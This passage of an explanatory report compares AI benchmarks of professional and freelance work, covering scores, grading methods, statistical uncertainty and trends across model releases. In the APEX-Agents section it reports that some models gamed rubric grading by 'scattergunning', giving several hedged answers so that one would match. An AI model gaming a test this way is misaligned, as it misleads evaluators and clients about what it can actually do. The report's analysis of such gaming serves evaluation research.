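| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Before July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | July 2026 |
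| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | July 2026 |

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, the figure Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* in early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. It succeeded on 38 projects in the full evaluation, which implies three successes among those 22, assuming no earlier verdicts changed.

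Each developer's later models scored at least as high as its earlier ones, but the gains before July 2026 were tiny. Manus 1.5 scored the same as Manus 1.0, and Manus 1.6 Max completed one more project. Opus 4.6 completed one more than Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 completed two more than GPT-5 at medium effort, but one more at its default setting.

Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest exception to the idea that newer models do better. It completed three projects, only one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranked below several older systems from other companies. The Decoder takes this as a sign that progress on the benchmark doesn't closely follow release dates. But with counts this low, the ranking depends on two or three verdicts. The leaderboard lists no Google model in the July 2026 set-up.

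Counting completed projects also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. The six projects that Manus completed at launch were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the collection's value, which is about half of Manus's share by number of projects. They averaged $287 each, below the collection's mean fee of $633 but above its median of $200. Manus therefore completed more than just the cheapest jobs, but none of the most expensive ones.

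### What the testers changed

| | Launch, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scale AI's computer-use software, the open scaffold OpenHands, or the agent's own product | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, both with computer use added |
| Time limit | 1 hour by default in the computer-use software | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
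| Tools | Included image, speech and video generators | Over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor where needed |
| Review | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to check its own work | A separate critic agent reviews the work and sends it back |

Claude Code and Codex CLI are the model developers' own coding agents. With computer use, a model repeatedly takes a screenshot and then clicks or types, so it can work in graphical programs such as Blender, a 3D modelling application. This did not always help in the tests at launch. GPT-5 completed four projects using text commands and two using the screen, and Mazeika and colleagues reported the better result.

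The Center for AI Safety gives two main reasons for the change. Publicly available scaffolds had improved, and using them keeps the test close to how people use the models. The testers also wanted to avoid understating what the models can do because of a weak set-up. Both are good reasons if the aim is to measure how much freelance work AI can do today, but they don't help with measuring how much better Opus 4.8 is than Opus 4.6.

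The higher spending limit probably mattered less than it appears to. At launch, the agents spent $2.34 per project on average and always stopped before reaching $30 because they thought they had finished, so a limit of $150 would have made no difference. The critic agent opens the files, compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and makes the worker agent keep revising until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that models tend to be too optimistic about their own work and that the critic improved the results, but it gives no figure for the improvement. It plans to study the effect of spending.

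The top score rose by 13.3 percentage points, from 2.5% to 15.8%, but it is unclear how much of that rise came from the models. Over the first 5.8 points, up to Opus 4.8's 8.3%, the scaffold, tools, time and review changed along with the models, so better models may account for most of those points or very few. Scores rose in small steps between earlier releases and then doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, which suggests that the new set-up contributed to the rise. Testing Opus 4.6 in the new set-up would help to settle this, but the leaderboard lists no older model tested that way. Controlled experiments of this kind exist for other benchmarks.

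The other 7.5 points are better evidence of a difference between models. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with the same time limit, applications and critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more per token, and the testers chose both limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The budget is therefore unlikely to explain a lead of 18 projects. Still, Fable 5 is the more expensive model, so its lead shows what a customer could get by paying more as well as by using a newer release.

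### Scores from November 2026

Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, the next version of Fable, on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Citing Anthropic's published comparisons, Hinchcliffe (*The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, against about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These percentages match 99, 51 and 50 of 240 projects, so the comparison probably used the full collection.

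If the conditions were the same as in July, Fable went from 38 completed projects to 99 in about four months, a larger gain than in the benchmark's entire history until then. But comparing the two sets of scores requires knowing who graded the new deliverables and which scaffold and budget the models had. Even an unchanged $150 limit would allow more attempts and revisions, because Fable 5.2 costs less per token than the version before it.

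Hinchcliffe calculates that the top score has doubled roughly every three months, but warns against projecting this forward because the score cannot exceed 100%. Another doubling would take it to about 83%, after which it could not double again.

### How much of a gap could be chance

The 240 projects are a sample of the work that freelancers do. With a different 240, each model's score would have been somewhat different, and so would the gap between them. If two models had each received their own random sample of *n* projects and scored *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how far it typically strays by chance, would be

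√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 completed 15 (6.3%). The gap is 2.1 percentage points, and the formula gives it a standard error of 2.4 points, so the models are about 0.9 standard errors apart. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much nearly 40% of the time, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better at this work.

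Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, a gap of 7.5 points with a standard error of 3.0, or about 2.5 standard errors. Equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is a gap of 1.9 standard errors. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on three projects and Manus 1.0 on six, a gap of only one standard error, so Gemini's low rank is not strong evidence that it is the worse model.

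This calculation wastes information because it treats the models' results as separate samples, when the models all attempted the same projects. In a comparison of two models, only the projects that one completed and the other failed are evidence of which is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of those projects.

The 20 and 15 successes of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could therefore mean very different things, depending on how far they overlap.

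| Projects both models completed | Only Opus 4.8 | Only GPT-5.5 | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 30% |
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 50% |

Opus 4.8's lead of five projects over GPT-5.5 would be fairly good evidence that it is the stronger model if it also completed everything GPT-5.5 did. If the two completed entirely different projects, they would have different strengths, and the lead would mean little. Scale Labs' leaderboard gives only the totals, with a note that the automation rate has no confidence interval, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The evidence for Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 depends less on overlap. Even with none, a split of 38 to 20 would happen by chance less than 3% of the time.

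Comparing models project by project removes the chance effects of which projects were included in the benchmark. Scores can still differ because of set-up, or because the same model might succeed at a project on one attempt and fail on another.

### An AI judge that overrated the new models

Each model's score requires hundreds of human evaluations, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate them. It built a judge from a frontier model, which opened both versions of each project in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The testers calibrated the judge on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of these models' projects on average, so the testers adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about the same share. They then tested the judge on work from two models not used in the calibration.

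| Models | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| The four older models, used for calibration | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as the humans did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge's weakness at using software. An evaluator has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom render was false, and a judge that can't reliably operate the program won't do that. Older models' work often failed in ways anyone could see, but newer models' work looks right on the surface, so a superficial check misses more of its faults.

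The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress, which is true of the models' order but not of the size of the gains. The two new models did a little over twice as well as the older four by the human evaluators' grades, but between five and six times as well by the judge's grades. Most of the improvement that a developer relying on the judge would have reported came from the judge's mistakes.

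Human evaluators might become more lenient for the same reason. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as AI work became more complex, and suggested giving evaluators more time or using more experienced ones. The original guideline was at most 20 minutes per project, which is plenty of time to spot a corrupted file but may be too little to notice one misplaced wall in a convincing architectural model.

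### Longer projects were not harder

On GDPval, models won less often on tasks that take professionals longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the professional had needed, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as that time increased.

Whether a model can complete a project seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game is quick for a skilled person, but the models can't do it. They can take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against summarising the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, because that measure only makes sense if longer tasks are harder for models.

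The flat pattern rests on few successes. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, but the researchers have human working times for only 84% of the collection, so only about 32 of its successes can be sorted by length. Dividing those into four groups leaves about eight successes per group, too few to detect a moderate decline.

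## Professional assignments marked against checklists

Rubrics didn't suit the Remote Labor Index's design projects, but they work better for banking and law, where many assignments have a right answer, such as a share price or the clause that a contract breaches. They are also quick to apply. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, collecting 30,720 attempts and about 125,000 verdicts from an AI judge. GDPval's experts spend an hour or more on each comparison, and at that rate one person would need about 15 years to grade that many attempts.

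### From a list of requirements to a score

A professional writes the task, works out the answer, and breaks it down into rubric items, which are short statements that are either true or false of a response. An AI judge reads the task and the response and marks each item as met or missed. Some tests don't need an AI judge. For example, EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office workflows listed in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, uses a program to check the final state of the company's databases.

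Testers can turn these marks into a score in two ways. With partial credit, the score is the share of checklist items a response meets, averaged over the tasks. With all-or-nothing grading, the score is the pass rate, which is the share of responses that meet every item.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) publishes a task that shows the difference. The model gets a clinical data dictionary, a file listing the codes on a study's forms, and is asked for the codes and values that identify patients who have arthritis or haven't left home for over four weeks. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's real attempt with a hypothetical better one.

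| Requirement | GPT-6 Astra | Imaginary better attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Lists no wrong codes for housebound patients | Met | Met |
| Lists all eight housebound codes | Missed (three of eight) | Met |
| Gives the right value for all eight | Missed | Met |
| Notes that the baseline form has no arthritis field | Missed | Missed |
| Lists no wrong arthritis fields | Met | Met |
| Lists both arthritis fields | Met | Met |
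| Gives the right value for both | Met | Met |
| **Partial credit** | 4/7 = 57% | 6/7 = 86% |
| **All-or-nothing** | Fail | Fail |

A release that improved from the first attempt to the second would gain 29 points of partial credit but still fail, so its pass rate would not change. If the next release only added the sentence about the baseline form, it would gain 14 points of partial credit and pass.

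The pass rate also depends on the number of requirements. If a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* rises from 80% to 90%, the pass rate on a task with four requirements, about the average on APEX-Agents, rises from 41% to 66%. With eleven requirements, the average on GDP.xlsx, it rises from 9% to 31%. The same improvement in *p* therefore raises the pass rate by about 60% on one test and more than triples it on the other.

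In real tasks, a model that meets one requirement is more likely to meet the others. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the requirements on APEX-Agents. If each task had four independent requirements, that would give a pass rate of about 2%. The model passed 24.0%, because many banking tasks have only one or two requirements and because a model that misunderstands a task tends to miss everything in it. The gap between the share of requirements met and the share of tasks passed can still be large. Surge AI, the data company that built both GDP.pdf and GDP.xlsx, reports that GPT-5.5 met 77% of the requirements on average on GDP.pdf, a related test with long documents, but passed only 25% of the tasks.

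A model can earn some partial credit by submitting an empty response. About a third of the 791 requirements in GDP.xlsx are prohibitions, such as not using pounds in place of dollars, or conditions that apply only if the response mentions something. An empty response meets nearly all of these. Every task also has other requirements, so an empty response never passes a task.

All-or-nothing grading magnifies the judge's mistakes, because one wrongly rejected requirement fails the whole response. Vidgen and colleagues checked their judge against human labels for 747 requirements. The judge was right 98.5% of the time, but it wrongly rejected 1.9% of the requirements that a response had met. If those errors were independent, a perfect response would fail about 7% of the time on a task with four requirements and 19% of the time on a task with eleven.

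### Banking, consulting and law: APEX-Agents

Mercor's tasks come from 33 invented projects. For each one, a team of professionals took roles such as partner, associate and client, and ran the project for five to ten days, sending emails and producing deliverables. The tasks are set among the files they left behind, an average of 166 per project. Brand and Burnham note that the clutter, which includes duplicate files and half-finished work unrelated to the task, is intentional. The model has no web access and, unlike on GDPval, has to find the right files itself.

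The 480 tasks are split equally among the three fields. About 88% require a written reply, and the rest require a document, spreadsheet or presentation. One of the shortest tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in a separate set of annual accounts. Experts who hadn't seen the tasks before completed 96 of them, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task, which is much less time than GDPval's tasks take.

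The table gives pass rates on the original version. The figures come from the paper, Brand and Burnham, and four Mercor announcements: *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*, *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*, *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* and *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*.

| Family | Pass rates, oldest release first |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5: 18.3%; GPT-5.2: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 34.9%; GPT-5.5: 38.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 37.7% |
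| Claude Opus | Opus 4.5: 18.4%; Opus 4.6: 30%; Opus 4.7: 33.9%; Opus 4.8: 42.5%; Opus 5: 43.5% |
| Gemini Flash | Gemini 3 Flash: 24.0%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 49.6% |
| Grok | Grok 4: 15.2%; Grok 4.5: 34.2% |

Every family improved a lot, although Mercor ran several later models at higher effort than the early ones. The way the professionals wrote the tasks may also have exaggerated the improvement. They could try a draft on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it based on the result, which tends to select tasks that those three models fail. All three scored about 18%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which weren't used in this way, scored 23% and 24%. Task selection may partly explain why the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, but Flash also used about eight times as many tokens, which may matter more. Grok 4 wasn't used to revise tasks either, and it scored only 15%. Still,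 the tasks weren't revised in response to any later release's results, which gives all later releases an advantage over the three models that were used.

The only decline in the table, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, is too small to mean anything, but Mercor's repeated runs are more informative. They show that Sol can do slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5, but less reliably. Given four attempts at each task, Sol succeeded at least once on 48.5% of tasks, against 45.8% for GPT-5.5, and all four times on 28.1%, against 30.8%. The gap between the two models was much larger on GDPval-AA, where Sol was expected to win 81% of comparisons. The APEX-Agents rubrics mostly check facts and figures, so they would miss any improvement in presentation that helped Sol win those comparisons.

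Partial credit can also change which field a model appears better at. Grok 4.5 passed more of the banking tasks (37.3%) than the legal ones (25.4%), but it met more of the requirements in law (52.2%) than in banking (44.2%). Legal tasks have more requirements on average (4.6 against 2.9), so a model has more chances to miss one and fail the task.

Readers can easily confuse the pass rate with the partial-credit score. Mercor's announcement gives Sol an overall pass rate of 37.7%, then scores of 60.2% in law, 59.5% in consulting and 42.3% in banking. The three fields are of equal size, so these scores average to 54% overall and must be partial credit. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes partial credit as the main basis for the leaderboard, although both the paper and the announcements rank models by pass rate.

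### When models give several answers

In July 2026, Mercor found that some models were raising their scores by hedging. When a valuation required choosing between the mean and the median, these models gave both results, whereas a banker would pick one. The rubric checked only whether the right answer was present, so two guesses had a better chance than one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*.

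Mercor removed the scores of models that did this, without naming them. Gemini 3.5 Flash was probably among them, because it had scored 49.6% and Mercor later announced Opus 5 as the new leader with 43.5%. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.1%, so the high score was at least reproducible.

Version 1.1 appeared in September with 80 tasks per field. Mercor's experts checked that each task had a single correct answer, though the information needed to settle it might be in an old email. Models are told to commit to one answer, and a new judge gives no credit for a hedged item. Despite that instruction, some older models lost more than 20% under the new judge, while most newer ones lost nothing. The stricter grading widened the gap between old and new releases. The wider gap reflects better instruction-following as much as better work in banking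 or law, though a client would want both.

Models also score higher on version 1.1 if they look for missing information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in about 15%. Sol's results improved significantly when it did search, so Bennett and colleagues attribute part of its low score to not searching.

Scores rose overall with version 1.1 of the test, so the new results can't be added to the earlier table. Claude Fable 5 scored 43.3% on the original and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on version 1.1, but that 25-point difference reflects both a new model and a new test. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are easier to compare, since both ran at maximum effort on version 1.1. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports 80.1% for Fable 5.2, a gain of 11.5 points, with a margin of error of just under five points on each score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with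 84.2%. Scores may not be able to rise much further, because the new judge wrongly rejected 8.0% of good items in Mercor's own check, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

### Questions about complete workbooks: GDP.xlsx

Surge AI's GDP.xlsx consists of 70 requests about spreadsheets, from 13 fields including construction, healthcare and insurance. The requests are short and rarely say where to look. One is for the location and number of a power cabinet, in a workbook with about 16,000 filled cells. The answer appears only in a diagram pasted onto one sheet, and Gemini 3.8 Flash named a different cabinet from a table. In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as ready for production when only one was cleared. It had missed a tab showing who was responsible for each outstanding certification.

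Over half the rubrics pair a requirement to list every correct item with a requirement to list nothing else. This prevents the hedging that affected APEX-Agents, since each extra guess risks failing the second requirement. The judge can open the workbook to check a claim, but it grades only the written answer, so well-formatted files earn no credit.

Garre and colleagues tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, using the same scaffold and judge for all of them. Each configuration had five attempts per task. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. The median was 19.3%. These figures exclude attempts that ran past the one-hour limit, so they don't penalize slow models for failing to finish.

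Five attempts per task reduce the effect of luck within a task, but with 70 tasks, Argon's score still has a standard error of up to 5.8 points. Argon scored 28 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore passed about 10%. Even if we treat the two results as separate samples, that lead is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance.

The newer model scored higher in both of the leaderboard's closer pairs (Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol). Sonnet 5.5 leads Sonnet 5 by at least four points, since no configuration outside the top three exceeded 25%, but a four-point lead would be less than one standard error by the same calculation. If the newer and older versions were equally good, the newer would still score higher in both pairs a quarter of the time. GDP.xlsx is therefore good evidence of progress from one generation of Gemini to the next, but weak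 evidence about smaller updates.

As with APEX-Agents, the choice of tasks favours later releases, because each author started from work in which AI models had already failed them.

### Eight-hour assignments: GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released GDPx on 2 November 2026 to replace GDPval with a benchmark closer to a working day. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, trading, biology, software, law and finance, and weights them equally. Under30CEO reports that the default time limit is eight hours per task and that the score is an average over three attempts. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files.

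Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, gives 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 8.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Safety filters lowered some of these scores. All 20 models scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. With zeros in both fields, Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 15% across the other nine.

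Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields are graded pass-or-fail and others on a continuous scale, so Opus 5.5's total score of 12% does not mean that it completed 12% of the tasks. The published results are also of little use for comparing successive releases, because the top places go to current models from different companies. SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months, which would allow such comparisons.

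A score of zero doesn't show any progress that falls short of a pass. Scores can rise once models start passing tasks, as they have on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.1%, and Gemini 4 Argon now scores 27.4%. The GPT models' scores rose and then fell, from 1.2% for GPT-5.4 to 4.1% for GPT-5.5 and 2.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on different tests

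OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests. For each model, OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting. The table's last column shows how much the odds of success rose, where the odds are the score divided by its distance from 100%.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 3.2 |
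| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, a science exam | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 | Not applicable |

AutomationBench tests models on workflows across simulated business applications. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version with 657 tasks. In this version, a model gets credit for each objective it completes, but none for a task if it breaks one of that task's guardrails.

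Agents' Last Exam covers 55 industries, and over 300 experts helped build it. Its developers publish one score for all the tasks and another that leaves out those requiring licensed software. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives Claude Fable 5 22.0%, but OpenAI's table gives the same model 48.7%. A different set of tasks or a switch to partial credit could explain the discrepancy. Either way, a score from one table shouldn't be subtracted from a score in the other.

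Some of the variation between tests comes from the percentage scale. Astra gained only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.7 on Agents' Last Exam, but its odds of success rose slightly more on GPQA, where there was little room left to improve. The scale can't explain why scores moved so much more on AutomationBench than on Agents' Last Exam, because the difference is just as clear in the odds. The Intelligence Index hadn't reached its ceiling either, with Fable 5.1 scoring 65.7, up from 62.1 for Fable 5.

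The tests also measure different skills. OpenAI greatly improved Astra's use of software, which matters a lot on AutomationBench and much less on a science exam. The Intelligence Index averages many tests, so a large gain in one skill raises it only a little. In the index's current version, AutomationBench counts for at most 10% of the total, so a 23-point gain there would add at most 2.3 points. OpenAI used an earlier version, whose weights may have been different.

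Because of the guardrail rule, better conduct could account for part of Astra's gain over Sol on AutomationBench. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, where lower scores are better, Sol scored 22.0% and Astra 2.4%. If the models broke AutomationBench's guardrails at those rates and were otherwise equally able, Astra would have scored only about 23% to Sol's 18.1%, so most of the gain would still need another explanation.

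One possible explanation is targeted training. OpenAI writes that Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", though it doesn't name any tests. Anthropic's models improved similarly on AutomationBench, from 17.4% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1, so the leap isn't unique to OpenAI. Developers can buy suitable training material from companies that also write or run the tests. Mercor, which runs APEX-Agents, licenses over 50,000 training tasks from its network of experts, and Tamindir reports that the 14 startups that wrote GDPx's tasks sell training data to AI companies. A model trained on such material may become more useful to customers who do the same kind of work, while improving less at everything else.

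Testing models on new tasks can help show how far a gain extends. Mercor wrote 132 additional tasks for GDPval and graded models on both the public tasks and the new ones. Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on the new ones, Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and 68.7%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.9% and 76.4%. All three may have scored lower on the new tasks because those tasks are harder, and with only 132 of them, Gemini 4 Argon's move from third to first could be chance. Testing Sol and Astra on new AutomationBench workflows would show whether Astra keeps its lead on tasks that neither model could have practised.

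## Studies that give many releases the same tasks

Comparing only two releases, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, can mislead if one was trained on tasks like those in the test or happens to suit the test's format. Some researchers therefore test many releases from different dates on the same tasks and estimate how fast the success rate rises with release date, so one unusual release changes the trend only slightly.

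Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so researchers often fit a logistic regression, which draws a straight line through the log-odds of success instead of the percentages:

log-odds of success = *α* + *δ* × release date + *β* × log₁₀(task length)

Here *α* sets the starting level and *δ* is the rate of progress. If dates are measured in years, the odds of success grow by a factor of e^*δ* each year. *β* is the effect of longer tasks and is usually negative.

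A positive *δ* doesn't mean that every release improved, because a series can rise quickly even if one release in five is worse than its predecessor. The trend also reflects everything that changed over time, such as the models' size and default settings, so it can't show why newer models do better.

### Workers rate 41 models

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, applied this design to a very wide range of work. The study kept the 11,768 of 18,786 O*NET tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

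The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. They all received the same prompt, ran at their default settings and could write at most 700 words. The raters, hired through the survey platform Prolific, were in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. A rater first confirmed that an example was realistic and typical of the task, then scored five models' answers by how a hypothetical manager would see them. The researchers didn't tell raters that the answers came from AI.

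| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers rated this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs redoing, wholly or mostly | 100% |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | Not given |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, minimum quality | 60.0% |
| 8 | Usable, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems. They ended up with 60,845 ratings and count a rating of 7 or above as success.

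OpenAI collected its GDPval scores over several launches, with changing tools and effort settings. In the MIT study, old and new models answered the same examples in the same format. Each rater judged several models side by side, so the raters' standards could not have changed between releases.

The researchers measured the trend using only the best models of each period. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, these models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across different task lengths, the gain was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. A rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 a year.

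Newer models also did better by similar amounts in nearly every group of occupations. Success rates ranged from 50% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (where the tasks were only the written parts of the job). Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks, whereas newer models did better than older ones on tasks of all lengths.

Mertens and colleagues extended the trend to 2030, when they expect models to produce usable answers for 88% to 97% of these tasks, depending on length, and answers at least as good as an average worker's for 85% to 96%. They call these forecasts upper bounds, because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly than they have so far. The forecasts also extrapolate more than four years from 15 months of data. Researchers could test the trend before 2030 by running the 2026 releases on the same examples,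 since it implies about 78% on the hour-and-a-half tasks by late 2026.

The success rates in the MIT study are much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The MIT study required less of models, which had only to write a few hundred words in answer to a complete brief, whereas a freelance animator has to produce a working file. The study is better evidence of how fast models are improving at written work than of how much of anyone's job they could take over.

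### Simpler tasks and more occupations

Experimental economists often pay people small amounts to do tedious tasks, such as counting the zeros in a grid, to measure how hard they work. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave eight of these "real-effort" tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and only an exactly correct answer counted.

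They compared releases within a tier, such as Claude Sonnet or Gemini Pro, to avoid comparing a new cheap model with an old expensive one. Newer releases scored higher than older ones in every tier, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly below Sonnet 4.5. Among the larger gains, accuracy rose by 22 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro and by 21 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the top score of 82.5%.

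Half of the tasks contributed little to these gains. Accuracy across all 23 models averaged at least 90% on adding numbers, finding a pair that sums to ten, decoding letters and completing sequences. If a model had perfect scores on those four, it would have to gain an average of 42 points on the other four to raise its overall average by 21. The hardest tasks were small sudoku puzzles (25% average accuracy), counting zeros (27%) and copying a string of symbols from an image (37%).

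The limit on answer length may have lowered some releases' scores. A model could produce at most 2,048 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and answers that ran over counted as wrong. A newer model that reasons at greater length could lose points here, although longer reasoning helps it elsewhere. The limit might explain Sonnet 4.6's small decline, but so might chance, since each model's average comes from only 160 answers.

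Copying symbols is a very small part of paid work, whereas *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) has test questions for all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, compared with GDPval's 44. Some questions come from 4.5 million public conversations between users and chatbots, and a model generated the rest. An AI judge compares each answer with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. Writing the questions cost under $1,000, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval. The scores predict how models do on GDPval's occupations better than general benchmarks do.

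Wan and colleagues tested only ten models, mostly from 2025, so their results can't show a trend over time. The models differed most on instructing and advising people, and least on checking things and keeping records. A benchmark full of record-keeping tasks could therefore show almost no difference between two releases even if one gave much better advice. Wan and colleagues' questions are simpler than GDPval's, and they concede that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality.

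### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses success rates to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with 50% success. Kwa, West and colleagues (March 2025) introduced the measure. They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

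METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR first pays experts to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which shows success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

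By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours took 20 months and is about five doublings, so the simple average is one doubling every four months.

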